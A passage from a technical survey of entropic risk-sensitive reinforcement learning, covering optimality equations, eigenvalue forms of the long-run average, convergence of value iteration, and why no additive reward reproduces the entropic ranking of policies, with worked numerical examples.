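For a risk-seeking agent, large gains cause the divergence instead. Even when β is too small for divergence, the agent may not choose the action with the highest mean, as another example from Baier and colleagues shows. One action pays a sure 2. The other pays 1 per visit to a state that repeats with probability 2/5, for a mean of about 1.67. At β = log 2, the agent prefers the second action, whose entropic value is log(6)/log(2) ≈ 2.58. That value is infinite for β ≥ log(5/2) ≈ 0.916.

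Risk aversion can also give a finite value to a problem whose expected total reward is infinite. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023), which studies processes with two opposing players and non-negative rewards, compares a sure total of 6 with an even chance of 2 or infinity. The gamble's mean is infinite, as is the mean of any other gamble with some chance of an infinite reward, so expected totals cannot be used to rank them. At β = −1 the gamble's certainty equivalent is 2 + log 2 ≈ 2.69, so the agent takes the 6. With non-negative rewards and a negative β, the value is finite whenever a finite total has positive probability.

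### Processes that never end

Without termination, even the meaning of the value is unclear. Baier and colleagues describe a plant population that grows by 30 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 25 per cent in a bad one, with equal probability. The mean population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, but the population dies out with probability 1, because one good and one bad year together multiply it by 0.975.

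The yearly factors can also be read as exp(−r), where r is the yearly reward of an agent with β = −1. The agent then loses 0.262 in a good year for the plants and gains 0.288 in a bad one. Its total reward tends to plus infinity with probability 1, so the certainty equivalent of the infinite-horizon total is plus infinity. But the certainty equivalent of the total over the first n years is −0.0247n, which tends to minus infinity. The result therefore depends on whether the limit or the certainty equivalent is taken first. The two orders agree for a stationary policy under which a finite process is sure to end.

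### Total reward when the process is sure to end

Su and colleagues assume that the process is transient, meaning that under every deterministic stationary policy the expected number of visits to each state other than a final one is finite. The final state has zero reward. They allow both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier work on exponential utility with undiscounted total rewards required all rewards to have the same sign, which makes either every state better than stopping or every state worse.

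For β < 0, write b(s, a) for the contribution from runs that end at this step, which is the probability of ending times exp(β r(s, a)). The optimality equation is

x(s) = min over a of { exp(β r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s′) + b(s, a) },

where the sum covers only the states from which the process continues. Su and colleagues prove that if the optimal value is finite, it is the only solution of this equation, and a deterministic stationary policy achieves it. No policy that uses the full history does better.

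Transience alone does not guarantee a finite value, as the breakdown example shows. Su and colleagues use a version of that example in which the last step has zero reward, which raises every value by 1 and leaves the threshold unchanged. In general, a stationary policy has a finite value only if the spectral radius of M, restricted to the states other than the final one, is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. In the one-state example it is q.

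They adapt three standard algorithms:

- Value iteration starts from x = 0 and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. For a negative β, x = 0 means that every state is worth plus infinity. The numbers then rise at each round towards the solution. In the example at β = −0.5 they run 0.824, 1.504, 2.064 and on to 4.69, whose logarithm divided by −0.5 is −3.09. At β = −0.7 they rise without limit.
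- Policy iteration solves the linear equations for one policy, switches to better actions and repeats. It has to start from a policy with a finite value, and Su and colleagues know of no practical way to find one.
- Linear programming maximises the sum of the x(s) subject to x(s) being at most the expression in braces for every action. In the example at β = −0.7, arbitrarily large x satisfy the constraint, so the program has no maximum.

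Solving the linear equations without checking the spectral radius can give a meaningless answer. At β = −0.7, the equation x = qx + q has the solution x = −146, which cannot be an average of exponentials because it is negative. In larger processes too, any solution of the linear equations has at least one negative entry whenever the spectral radius exceeds 1. Rounding is also a concern because the factors exp(βr) are usually irrational, and Su and colleagues leave the effect of rounding errors open.

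In the gambler's ruin problem, a gambler wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops when they reach a capital of 7, go broke or choose to quit. Su and colleagues optimise its entropic value at risk by solving the entropic problem for a grid of β. At a level of 0.2, the best policy always quits immediately. At 0.4, it bets one unit whenever the gambler has more than one, and at 0.9 it bets more and ends with either 7 or nothing. Each policy depends only on the current capital.

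Random stopping and discounting can give the same expected return but different certainty equivalents under the entropic objective. Suppose a process costs 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no randomness, the certainty equivalent is −2 at every β. If instead the process stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the mean return is still −2, but the certainty equivalent is −6.06 at β = −0.5 and minus infinity once β falls to −0.527. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong model of termination for a risk-averse agent.

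### Why the update need not be a contraction

The classical discounted update multiplies the largest error in any guess by at most the discount factor each round, while the exponential update can enlarge it. Suppose state A has reward −1 and leads to state B, which has reward 0 and leads to the end. At β = −1, an error of 1 in the guess for x(B) becomes an error of about 2.72 in x(A) after one round. That round also corrects x(B), which does not depend on any guess, so the second round corrects x(A). The error after a single round depends on the row sums of M, but its long-run behavior depends on the spectral radius, which is 0 here.

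Su and colleagues avoid this with a weighted norm, which gives the error in each state its own weight. If errors at A count a tenth as much as errors at B, the weighted error falls from 1 to 0.272 instead of growing to 2.72. They prove that such weights exist whenever the values are bounded.

Returning to the certainty-equivalent scale does not restore a fixed shrinkage factor. In the one-state example, one round multiplies a small error in V by x/(x + 1). This multiplier is 0.5 when V is 0 but approaches 1 as V falls, so no single factor below 1 bounds it for every guess of V.

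### The long-run average as an eigenvalue

If the process never ends, the agent can compare policies by how much certainty equivalent they earn per step:

g = lim (1/(βn)) log E[exp(β × total reward over n steps)].

The average inside the logarithm comes from Mⁿ. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a non-negative matrix that links every state to every other has a positive largest eigenvalue λ, with an eigenvector y whose entries are all positive. The average therefore grows or shrinks like λⁿ, and g = (1/β) log λ. For the machine's owner at β = −1, λ is 0.650 and g is 0.430, compared with a mean reward of 0.5 per step.

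The best policy solves an eigenvalue problem with a choice in it. For β < 0,

λ y(s) = min over a of exp(β r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) y(s′),

and for β > 0 the minimum becomes a maximum. Setting λ = exp(βg) and y = exp(βh) gives the form in ordinary units:

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βh(s′)) }.

The relative value function h measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Adding a constant to h does not change these differences, so we can set h = 0 in a reference state. In Howard and Matheson's analysis, the certainty equivalent over n steps approaches ng + h(s) plus a constant.

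*Ergodic Risk-sensitive control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) interprets h for a fixed policy as the certainty equivalent of the rewards in excess of g, summed until the process reaches the reference state. If the good machine is the reference state, replacing a worn machine costs 0.5, and subtracting g = 0.430 for that step gives h(worn) = −0.930.

If g and a bounded h satisfy the equation, then g is optimal. The equation implies that g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + ρ_β[h(S′)] for every action a. Applying this inequality n times, with the tower property, shows that ng + h(s) is at least the certainty equivalent of n steps' reward plus the smallest value of h. Dividing by n removes the effect of h as n grows, so no policy can average more than g. In the machine example, replacing a worn machine scores −0.5 and keeping it scores 0.2 − 0.930 = −0.730, so replacing is optimal at β = −1.

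### When the equation has a solution

Howard and Matheson assumed that the process is irreducible (it can get from any state to any other) and aperiodic (its returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle) under every stationary policy. Biswas and Borkar report that irreducibility under every stationary policy is enough for a solution to exist at every nonzero β. The eigenvector is then unique up to scale, the best growth rate is the same from every state, and any policy that picks optimal actions in the equation is optimal. They write the problem for costs and warn that flipping the sign of the reward alone does not turn minimising into maximising. The sign of β must change too.

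The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The machine example violates it, because an owner who always keeps a worn machine never has a good one again, but its equation still has a solution at every negative β. The example does meet a weaker condition, that for any two states some stationary policy leads from the first to the second. In general, this weaker condition guarantees a solution only if |β| times the range of the rewards is small enough.

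In the risk-neutral case, it is enough for each policy to lead to a single recurrent class, a set of states that the process keeps revisiting and never leaves once it has entered. A risk-averse agent needs a stronger condition. Suppose state A costs 1 per step and repeats with probability ½; otherwise the process moves to state B and stays there at no cost. The long-run mean cost per step is 0 from either state. At β = −1, however, the eigenvalue for A is ½e ≈ 1.359, so the growth rate from A is −0.307. The agent values an endless future as though it lost 0.307 at every step, even though the process spends only two steps in A on average. At β = −0.5, the eigenvalue for A is below 1 and the loss disappears. The threshold is |β| = 0.693, the same as in the breakdown example.

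For a fixed policy, Biswas and Borkar state that the eigenvalue equation has a solution for every reward function if and only if there is a single recurrent class and the process reaches it within a bounded number of steps. The second requirement fails here because the process can stay in state A for any length of time.

Bäuerle and colleagues add a mixing condition, which requires the next-state distributions from any two states, under any two actions, to overlap. They then show that the possible values of β divide into closed intervals, with one stationary policy optimal throughout each. If the risk-neutral problem has only one best stationary policy, that policy remains optimal for all β close enough to 0, so a small amount of risk aversion changes the value but not the policy.

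### Computing the growth rate

Howard and Matheson's policy iteration first evaluates the current policy by solving g + h(s) = r(s) + ρ_β[h(S′)], with h = 0 in one state. This amounts to finding the largest eigenvalue of M and its eigenvector. It then picks the action in each state that maximizes r(s, a) + ρ_β[h(S′)], and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

Relative value iteration avoids solving for the eigenvector. It applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation to a guess for h, takes the result in the reference state as the new estimate of g, and subtracts that estimate from the values in all states. For the machine at β = −1, starting from h = 0, the first four estimates of g are 1, 0.522, 0.364 and 0.478, and later estimates converge to 0.430. Without the subtraction, the values would drift by g each round.

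Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026), in *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, update g differently. In the notation used here, one round computes

h_new(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − g + ρ_β[h(S′)] },

with h counted as 0 whenever S′ is the reference state, and then moves g by a small step times h_new in the reference state. The step corrects g in the right direction once h has settled, meaning that another round with the same g would leave h unchanged. The settled value in the reference state is positive if g is too low, negative if g is too high and 0 only if g is correct. The algorithm does not wait for h to settle before it moves g. A second version, named after the Gauss–Seidel method for linear equations, uses each new h(s) as soon as it is available.

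Convergence is harder to prove than for expected rewards because the risk-neutral update contracts everywhere, while this one contracts only locally, by a factor that depends on the size of the current values. If g is too high, the equation for h may have no finite solution, for the same reason that the undiscounted infinite-horizon total failed. Anugu and colleagues therefore start from an estimate of g no higher than the true value, such as the growth rate of any stationary policy. Assuming irreducibility under every stationary policy, they prove that the errors shrink geometrically for small enough steps. Earlier proofs for relative value iteration also needed aperiodicity, a positive chance of staying put in every state, or a transformed version of the process.

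Anugu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a single-server queue, where the controller chooses how hard the server works, and on a graph that the controller tries to leave as fast as possible. The Gauss–Seidel version did particularly well on the queue when risk sensitivity was high. Large steps made quick progress but did not always converge, and small ones were slow, so they start with large steps and reduce them near the solution.

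The eigenvalue equation also extends to two controllers with opposite aims. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) replaces the minimum over actions with a maximum over one controller's actions of the minimum over the other's. The eigenvalue is still unique, and the eigenvector is still unique up to scale. The paper computes both from a fixed point in action values, which have one entry for each state and pair of actions.

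## Why no ordinary reward function gives the same preferences

Most reinforcement-learning software maximises an expected sum of rewards. A designer who wants a cautious agent cannot, in general, reproduce the preferences of the entropic objective by changing only the reward, for instance by making losses count more than gains. In some processes, with the states, actions and transition probabilities held fixed, no reward function r′(s, a) has an expected sum over the steps that ranks all policies in the same order as ρ_β of the original return.

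### Two gambles and a coin

Suppose a process has two stages. In each stage the agent either accepts 0 or gambles, winning or losing 1 with equal probability. The gambles are independent, and the second stage is the same whatever happens in the first. At β = −1, one gamble is worth −log(½(e + e⁻¹)) = −log(1.543) = −0.434.

| Policy | Average of exp(−return) | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble in stage one only | 1.543 | −0.434 |
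| Gamble in stage two only | 1.543 | −0.434 |
| Toss a fair coin in each stage to decide whether to gamble | 1.617 | −0.480 |

In the last row, each stage contributes a factor of ½(1 + 1.543) = 1.272, and the two factors multiply to 1.617.

Suppose some reward r′ gave the same ranking. Let g₁ and k₁ be its values for gambling and for accepting 0 in stage one, and g₂ and k₂ its values in stage two. Gambling only in stage one gives an expected total of g₁ + k₂, and gambling only in stage two gives k₁ + g₂. These totals must be equal because the entropic agent is indifferent between the two policies. The coin-tossing policy's expected total is ½(g₁ + k₁) + ½(g₂ + k₂), the average of the other two, so it must tie with them. But the entropic agent ranks it strictly lower, so no such r′ exists. Discounting the second stage would only multiply g₂ and k₂ by γ, and the same argument would apply.

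An expected sum of rewards depends only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. All three policies gamble once on average, but the coin-tossing agent gambles twice in a quarter of its runs and never in another quarter. On the exponential scale, the first gamble adds 0.543 to the average and a second adds 0.838. Compared with gambling exactly once, the runs with two gambles therefore raise the average by more than the runs with none lower it.

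### The same failure without coins

Among the deterministic policies in this example, a reward of −0.434 per gamble gives the right ranking, because the certainty equivalents of independent stages add. But random transitions cause the same problem even when policies are deterministic.

Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability. On the left it passes through two states and can collect a reward of 1 or nothing in each. On the right it can collect 0.5 or nothing. The table gives certainty equivalents at β = −1 for four deterministic policies.

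| | Collects nothing in the first left state | Collects 1 in the first left state |
|---|---|---|
| Collects 1 in the second left state, nothing on the right | 0.380 | 0.566 |
| Collects nothing in the second left state, 0.5 on the right | 0.219 | 0.719 |

In the left column, the agent prefers the extra 1 on the left, and in the right column, it prefers the extra 0.5 on the right. Once the left branch gives a reward of 1, a risk-averse agent prefers to improve the branch with the lower reward. Under any additive reward, the first left state contributes the same amount to both policies in a column, so it cannot reverse their order.

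### What an additive reward assumes

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the assumption that fails here. They start from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a rational agent maximises the expectation of some utility. To these they add memorylessness, which requires that an agent comparing two futures from a state can ignore how it got there. They prove that preferences satisfy all of these axioms exactly when the utility of a run has the form

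u(a step, then the rest) = r′ + m · u(the rest),

with a reward r′ and a positive multiplier m for each transition. An ordinary reward function has m = 1 throughout. That takes a stronger axiom, additivity, by which a change to the early part of one branch never alters how the agent trades improvements in that branch against improvements elsewhere. The left–right example violates it.

Exponential utility is memoryless without being additive. With u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β, splitting off a first reward r from the remaining return G gives

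u(r + G) = u(r) + exp(βr) u(G).

The reward is u(r) and the multiplier is exp(βr). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that the multiplier is unique wherever the rest of the run can matter, so choosing different rewards cannot change it to 1.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the axiom that values change continuously with probabilities. The same equation still holds, but the rewards become vectors with entries in order of priority, and the multipliers become matrices.

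### The theorem of Skalse and Abate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion for discounted returns. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, and a reward function expresses the task if its expected discounted return puts the policies in that order. They prove that if the discount factor is at least ½ and two reward functions put all conceivable infinite sequences of state–action pairs in the same order, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant.

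An entropic agent values a guaranteed return at exactly that amount, so it prefers larger guaranteed returns to smaller ones. A replacement reward that works for all transition probabilities must therefore rank all runs by their original return G. By the theorem, the replacement return is bG + a for some b > 0. Its expectation ranks policies by the mean of G, which is the risk-neutral objective.

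The proof uses the fact that a run's return depends only on the discounted count of each state–action pair. A run that uses just two pairs is a string of zeros and ones in which the entry at step t has weight γᵗ. When γ is at least ½, the weighted sums fill the whole interval between the smallest and largest sums, as binary expansions do at γ = ½. The return under each reward function is linear in these counts, and two linear functions that rank so many points the same way can differ only by a scale and a constant. At γ = 0.4 the sums leave gaps in the interval, since a string that starts with 0 totals at most 0.667 and a string that starts with 1 totals at least 1.

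Skalse and Abate leave open whether their condition on γ is necessary, but the theorem needs some such condition. With γ = 0.1 and three actions, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 put all runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, because the first step at which two runs differ always determines which has the higher return. Yet neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

For exponential utility, the condition on γ is unnecessary. Suppose the return under r′ were always −exp(βG). Put a step with reward r in front of a run with return g. The new utility is r′ − γ exp(βg) by the additive rule and −exp(β(r + γg)) by definition, so

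r′ − γ exp(βg) + exp(βr) exp(βγg) = 0

for every return g that a run can have. The left side is a sum of a constant and two exponentials with different rates, and it vanishes for at most two values of g. Any process with two different rewards to choose from has infinitely many returns.

The theorem covers all conceivable runs, but a particular environment may allow only a few of them. If the process is a tree, with only one route to each state, a reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. In the two-step tree from earlier sections, a designer could set the reward to zero until the end and then to −exp(−return). The expected reward is −0.371 for the safe plan and −0.514 for the gambling plan, so the plans rank as they do under the entropic objective at β = −1. The two-stage process above is not a tree, because the second stage is the same state after a win, a loss or no gamble.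 Skalse and Abate object that a designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

### Matching only the best policy

Finding a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal is much easier. For any deterministic stationary policy, a reward of 0 for taking the policy's action and −1 for any other action is enough. Skalse and Abate also characterise which sets of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward. Each such set contains all the policies, randomised or not, that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. No reward therefore makes the policies that always go in the same direction the only optimal ones, since a policy that mixes two directions would be optimal too. Similarly, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability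 the only optimal policy.

The undiscounted entropic objective with a finite horizon passes this test if the state includes the time. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it chooses only actions with the highest Q⋆ in each state. An ordinary reward with the same optimal policies therefore exists, but the designer has to solve the entropic problem to write it down.

Such a reward is also a poor guide for an agent that is still learning, because it penalises a harmless deviation as heavily as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate define tasks as orderings of policies because learning algorithms seldom reach the optimum in complex environments, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

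There are still ways to obtain the entropic ranking from an expectation. Each one changes something that an ordinary reward function would leave alone.

### Adding the Jensen gap to the reward

The simplest repair adds the missing risk adjustment to the reward. For a deterministic policy without discounting, the entropic recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(S′)] + (ρ_β[V(S′)] − E[V(S′)]).

The last bracket is the Jensen gap of the next state's value. Moving it into the reward gives an ordinary expected-value recursion with the correct values.

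The gap depends on what the agent will do later. At the root of the two-step tree, at β = −1, the next states are worth 2 and 0.5 if the agent will play safe in d, and the gap is −0.258. If it will gamble in d, the next states are worth 2 and 0.114, and the gap is −0.391. The state and action at the root are the same in both cases, so a reward function assigns them a single number, which cannot equal both gaps.

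Holding the gap fixed at its value for the best policy gives another reward with the right optimum, but constructing that reward requires solving the problem first. It also values the gambling plan at 0.799, when the correct value is 0.666.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, write the gap as a divergence. In the notation used here, it is KL(p ‖ q⋆)/β, where p is the true transition distribution and q⋆ is p weighted by exp(βV(s′)) and rescaled to sum to 1. The gap is zero exactly when all possible next states have the same value, so deterministic transitions need no correction.

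### Turning the multiplier into a chance of stopping

The exponential form is an expected-value recursion in which products replace sums. When β is negative and no reward is negative, its multipliers exp(βr) lie between 0 and 1 and can be treated as survival probabilities. If the process survives each step with probability exp(βr) and otherwise enters an extra state where nothing more happens, the average of exp(βG) is the probability of surviving to the horizon. A risk-averse entropic agent minimises that probability, which is the same as maximising expected reward when the only reward is 1 for entering the extra state.

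With a fixed horizon, negative rewards are not a problem, because adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy equally. In the two-stage example, adding 1 makes the reward 1 for the safe option and 0 or 2 for the gamble. The survival probability is then 0.209 for gambling in exactly one stage and 0.219 for tossing a coin in each stage to decide whether to gamble, which is the correct order.

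This approach requires changing the transitions, which a designer can do in a simulator but rarely in the world. Survival may also become too rare to learn from. If the adjusted rewards add up to about 20, only about two runs in a billion survive, and the ranking of policies depends on how often runs survive.

### Adding the running total to the state

In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder keep the transitions and enlarge the state. The new state is a pair (s, y), where y is the reward collected so far. The agent receives nothing along the way and u(y) at the end. With n steps left, the best expected utility satisfies

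Wₙ(s, y) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) Wₙ₋₁(s′, y + r(s, a)),  W₀(s, y) = u(y).

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, and it works for any continuous, increasing utility. In the two-stage example, the second stage has three states, with running totals of −1, 0 and 1. The expected final reward −exp(−y) is −1.543 for the policies that gamble in one stage only and −1.617 for the coin-tossing policy.

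The enlarged table can be much bigger than the original. If every reward is −1, 0 or 1, there are at most 2T + 1 totals after T steps. If the possible rewards differ from step to step, even two possible rewards per step can produce up to 2ᵀ totals.

For exponential utility, Bäuerle and Rieder prove that Wₙ(s, y) is exp(βy) times a function of s alone, so an entropic agent can choose well without knowing the running total y. An expected-reward program still needs y to score each run.

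Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, build learning algorithms on this construction. They study objectives of the form

max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where b is a budget that the agent sets at the start and reduces by each reward it collects. Conditional value at risk has this form for one choice of u. For the exponential utility with β < 0, the best budget is ρ_β[X] itself, and the maximum is ρ_β[X] too. Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary risk-neutral learner finds the best policy on the enlarged state, given the right initial budget. The learner does not need to estimate how the budget changes, since that is plain subtraction.

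They justify the budget on the grounds that risk measures applied to the whole return have no Bellman equation. The undiscounted entropic objective does have one, so for this objective the budget's benefit is access to standard algorithms. The accuracy guarantee also weakens as risk aversion grows. For returns between 0 and 1, the bound on the learner's total shortfall includes the largest absolute value of u on the interval from −1 to 1, which is 1.72 at β = −1 and about 2,200 at β = −10.

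### Reweighting the transitions

The relative-entropy formula, which an earlier section used without proof, gives an expected-value recursion on the original states. To derive it, let X be a random amount with distribution p, and define the reweighted distribution

q⋆(x) = p(x) exp(βx) / E[exp(βX)].

For any other distribution q on the same outcomes, write out the divergence between q and q⋆:

KL(q ‖ q⋆) = Σ q log(q/p) − β E_q[X] + log E[exp(βX)].

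The first term on the right is KL(q ‖ p), and the last is βρ_β[X]. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

ρ_β[X] = E_q[X] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p) + (1/β) KL(q ‖ q⋆).

This holds for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. For negative β the last term is therefore at most zero, so E_q[X] + (1/|β|) KL(q ‖ p) is at least ρ_β[X], with equality only at q = q⋆. This gives the minimum in the relative-entropy formula. For positive β the signs reverse and the minimum becomes a maximum, with an imaginary helper in place of the opponent. Setting q = p gives the expression for the Jensen gap.

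Apply the identity to the next state's value, with q = q⋆. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ q⋆(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − (1/β) KL(q⋆ ‖ p),

where q⋆(s′ | s, a) is proportional to p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)). This is an expected-value recursion with different transition probabilities and an extra reward, which is positive when β is negative.

At the root of the two-step tree, u and d each have true probability ½. At β = −1, the calculation for the two plans is as follows.

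| Plan in d | Value of u | Value of d | Reweighted probabilities of u and d | Reweighted mean | Divergence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.774 | 0.218 | 0.992 |
| Gamble | 2 | 0.114 | 0.13 and 0.87 | 0.363 | 0.303 | 0.666 |

Reweighting step by step gives the same probabilities as reweighting complete runs. Under the gambling plan, the reweighted probability of reaching d is 0.868, and the reweighted probability of then losing 0.5 is 0.924, so the reweighted probability of the loss is 0.868 × 0.924 = 0.802. Reweighting complete runs by exp(−return) also gives 0.802. The true probability of the loss is 0.25.

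Like the Jensen gap, the transition probabilities at the root depend on the later policy. They change when the agent changes its decision about d, so there is no single ordinary process in which to compare the two plans. This dependence is also why Anugu and colleagues obtain only a local contraction for the long-run average, although the relative-entropy form makes their update additive.

Freezing the probabilities and the divergence term at their values for the best policy gives an ordinary process with the right optimum. For negative β, the frozen probabilities are not the worst ones for other policies, so the frozen process can only overvalue them. The values it gives them never exceed the optimal value. For the gambling plan it gives 0.676, compared with the correct 0.666 and the 0.799 from the frozen Jensen gap.

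An algorithm that uses p in place of q⋆ loses the risk adjustment. Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithm in the recursion with the relative-entropy formula and learn a transition model to stand in for q⋆. But they train the model to fit the observed transitions, so it approaches p. As they acknowledge, the value estimates then come from an ordinary expected-value recursion with an extra term for the entropy of the transitions. When β is negative, this term becomes a bonus for unpredictable transitions once it is converted back into units of reward, which is the opposite of risk aversion.

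### The link to robust control

Robust control seeks policies that work even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. The relative-entropy formula shows that the risk-averse agent's problem is equivalent to a robust control problem. Zhang and colleagues call the problem a soft robust Markov decision process when the imaginary opponent is penalized for changing the probabilities. Standard robust planning instead guards against the worst transition probabilities within a fixed set. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Takayuki Osogami established this equivalence for exponential utility in 2012, and Bäuerle and Glauner later extended it to a class of coherent risk measures.

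For a risk-averse agent, the identity yields a guarantee. If the true distribution of runs under a policy is q instead of p, then

E_q[G] ≥ ρ_β[G] − (1/|β|) KL(q ‖ p).

Suppose the agent plays safe in d at β = −1, and the chance of reaching d is really 0.9 instead of 0.5. The divergence is 0.368, so the mean return is at least 0.992 − 0.368 = 0.624. The actual mean is 0.65. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) formally defines robustness to model changes and proves that risk-averse policies satisfy it.

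For processes that never end, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) similarly connects the long-run entropic cost per step to the worst average cost over all Markov chains whose time-averaged divergence from the true one stays within a fixed limit. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* describe the optimality equation for the long-run average as a game between the controller and nature. They print the relative-entropy formula with a sign error and a missing factor, so another source is safer for that formula.

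How far this reading justifies the entropic objective depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The opponent's penalty for changing a probability is the same whether it belongs to a coin known to be fair or was estimated from five observations. A designer worried about bad estimates would want a smaller penalty in the second case. The guarantee also gives no protection against events that the agent's model rules out, because any distribution that gives them positive probability has infinite divergence from p.

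### Entropy-regularised learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs contain a formula that looks like the entropic recursion and has a different purpose. Entropy-regularised learning adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's own choices, which helps it explore. With a weight α > 0 on the bonus, the equations are

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),  Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The soft Bellman equation takes a logarithm of a sum over actions and a plain mean over next states, whereas the undiscounted entropic optimality equations take a logarithm over next states and a plain maximum over actions. The distribution that solves the inner problem in the soft Bellman equation is the agent's policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). In the entropic equations, it is a distorted version of the transition probabilities.

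In state d, with α = 1 and no discounting, the entropy-regularised agent compares the means 0.75 and 0.5 and gambles with probability 0.56. That probability would be the same if the gamble paid 100 or −98.5, since only the mean matters. The entropic agent at β = −1 always takes the safe action. For this reason, Jonnalagadda and colleagues use soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularised algorithm, as their risk-neutral baseline.

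With n actions available, α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) equals α log n plus the entropic certainty equivalent, at β = 1/α, of the value of an action drawn uniformly at random. A positive β means risk seeking, but here it applies only to the randomness in the agent's own choice of action. Making α smaller raises this β, which only moves the policy closer to always taking the action with the highest mean. It does not make the agent more willing to accept risk from the environment.

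## Discounted returns: a risk parameter that shrinks over time

Most of the entropic recursions so far assumed no discounting. Now let the agent maximise ρ_β[G₀], a single certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return

G₀ = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ < 1.

This is a static objective. Counting steps from 0 gives the reward at step t the weight γᵗ.

### The step that fails

The derivation starts as before. The rule for constants takes out the first reward and leaves

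Q₀(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_β[γG₁ | S₀ = s, A₀ = a].

The discount factor γ can be pulled out of an expectation, but not out of ρ_β with β unchanged. Suppose a fair coin flip pays 0 or 2 one step from now, with γ = 0.9 and β = −1. The discounted return is 0 or 1.8, which is worth 0.540 under ρ_β. The undiscounted flip is worth 0.566, and multiplying that by 0.9 gives only 0.510. The second calculation is too low because it applies the same proportional risk penalty to a stake of 1.8 as to a stake of 2.

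Hau and colleagues point to the same obstacle in a process with two steps and one action. Their repair uses the scaling identity, ρ_β[γX] = γρ_{βγ}[X]. At a parameter of −0.9 the flip is worth 0.600, and 0.9 × 0.600 is the correct 0.540. Each further step brings another factor γ, so the parameter at step t has to be

βₜ = βγᵗ.

Define the values with this parameter:

Vₜ(s) = ρ_{βₜ}[Gₜ | Sₜ = s],  Qₜ(s, a) = ρ_{βₜ}[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

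Then, for a given state and action,

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_{βₜ}[γGₜ₊₁]

= r(s, a) + γ ρ_{βₜ₊₁}[Gₜ₊₁]

= r(s, a) + γ ρ_{βₜ₊₁}[Vₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁)].

The second line is the scaling identity, since γβₜ = βₜ₊₁. The third is the tower property, which applies because the inner and outer evaluations both use βₜ₊₁. Written out, the equations for a policy πₜ are

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/βₜ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁(s′)),

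Vₜ(s) = (1/βₜ) log Σ πₜ(a | s) exp(βₜQₜ(s, a)).

The parameter in front of the first logarithm is βₜ and the one inside the exponential is βₜ₊₁. For the best policy, the maximum replaces the certainty equivalent over actions:

Q⋆ₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/βₜ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βₜ₊₁V⋆ₜ₊₁(s′)),  V⋆ₜ(s) = max over a of Q⋆ₜ(s, a).

### The same equations in today's money

Multiplying every value by γᵗ expresses it in the money of step 0. With Wₜ = γᵗV⋆ₜ, the optimality equation becomes

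Wₜ(s) = max over a of { γᵗ r(s, a) + ρ_β[Wₜ₊₁(S′)] }.

This is the undiscounted recursion with a constant β and rewards that shrink over time. A discounted process with a finite horizon is therefore an undiscounted one whose rewards depend on the step, so the earlier proof that history-dependent policies do no better still applies. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the time is optimal.

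It also explains why the tower property holds here even though the parameter changes. Acciaio and Penner proved that the property fails when an agent's risk parameter varies over time, but this agent's parameter is constant when measured in today's money. The schedule βγᵗ converts that constant into the money of step t, just as −1 per dollar becomes −0.01 for each cent.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add the weight z = γᵗ to the state. Since z depends only on t, the value table grows linearly with the number of steps.

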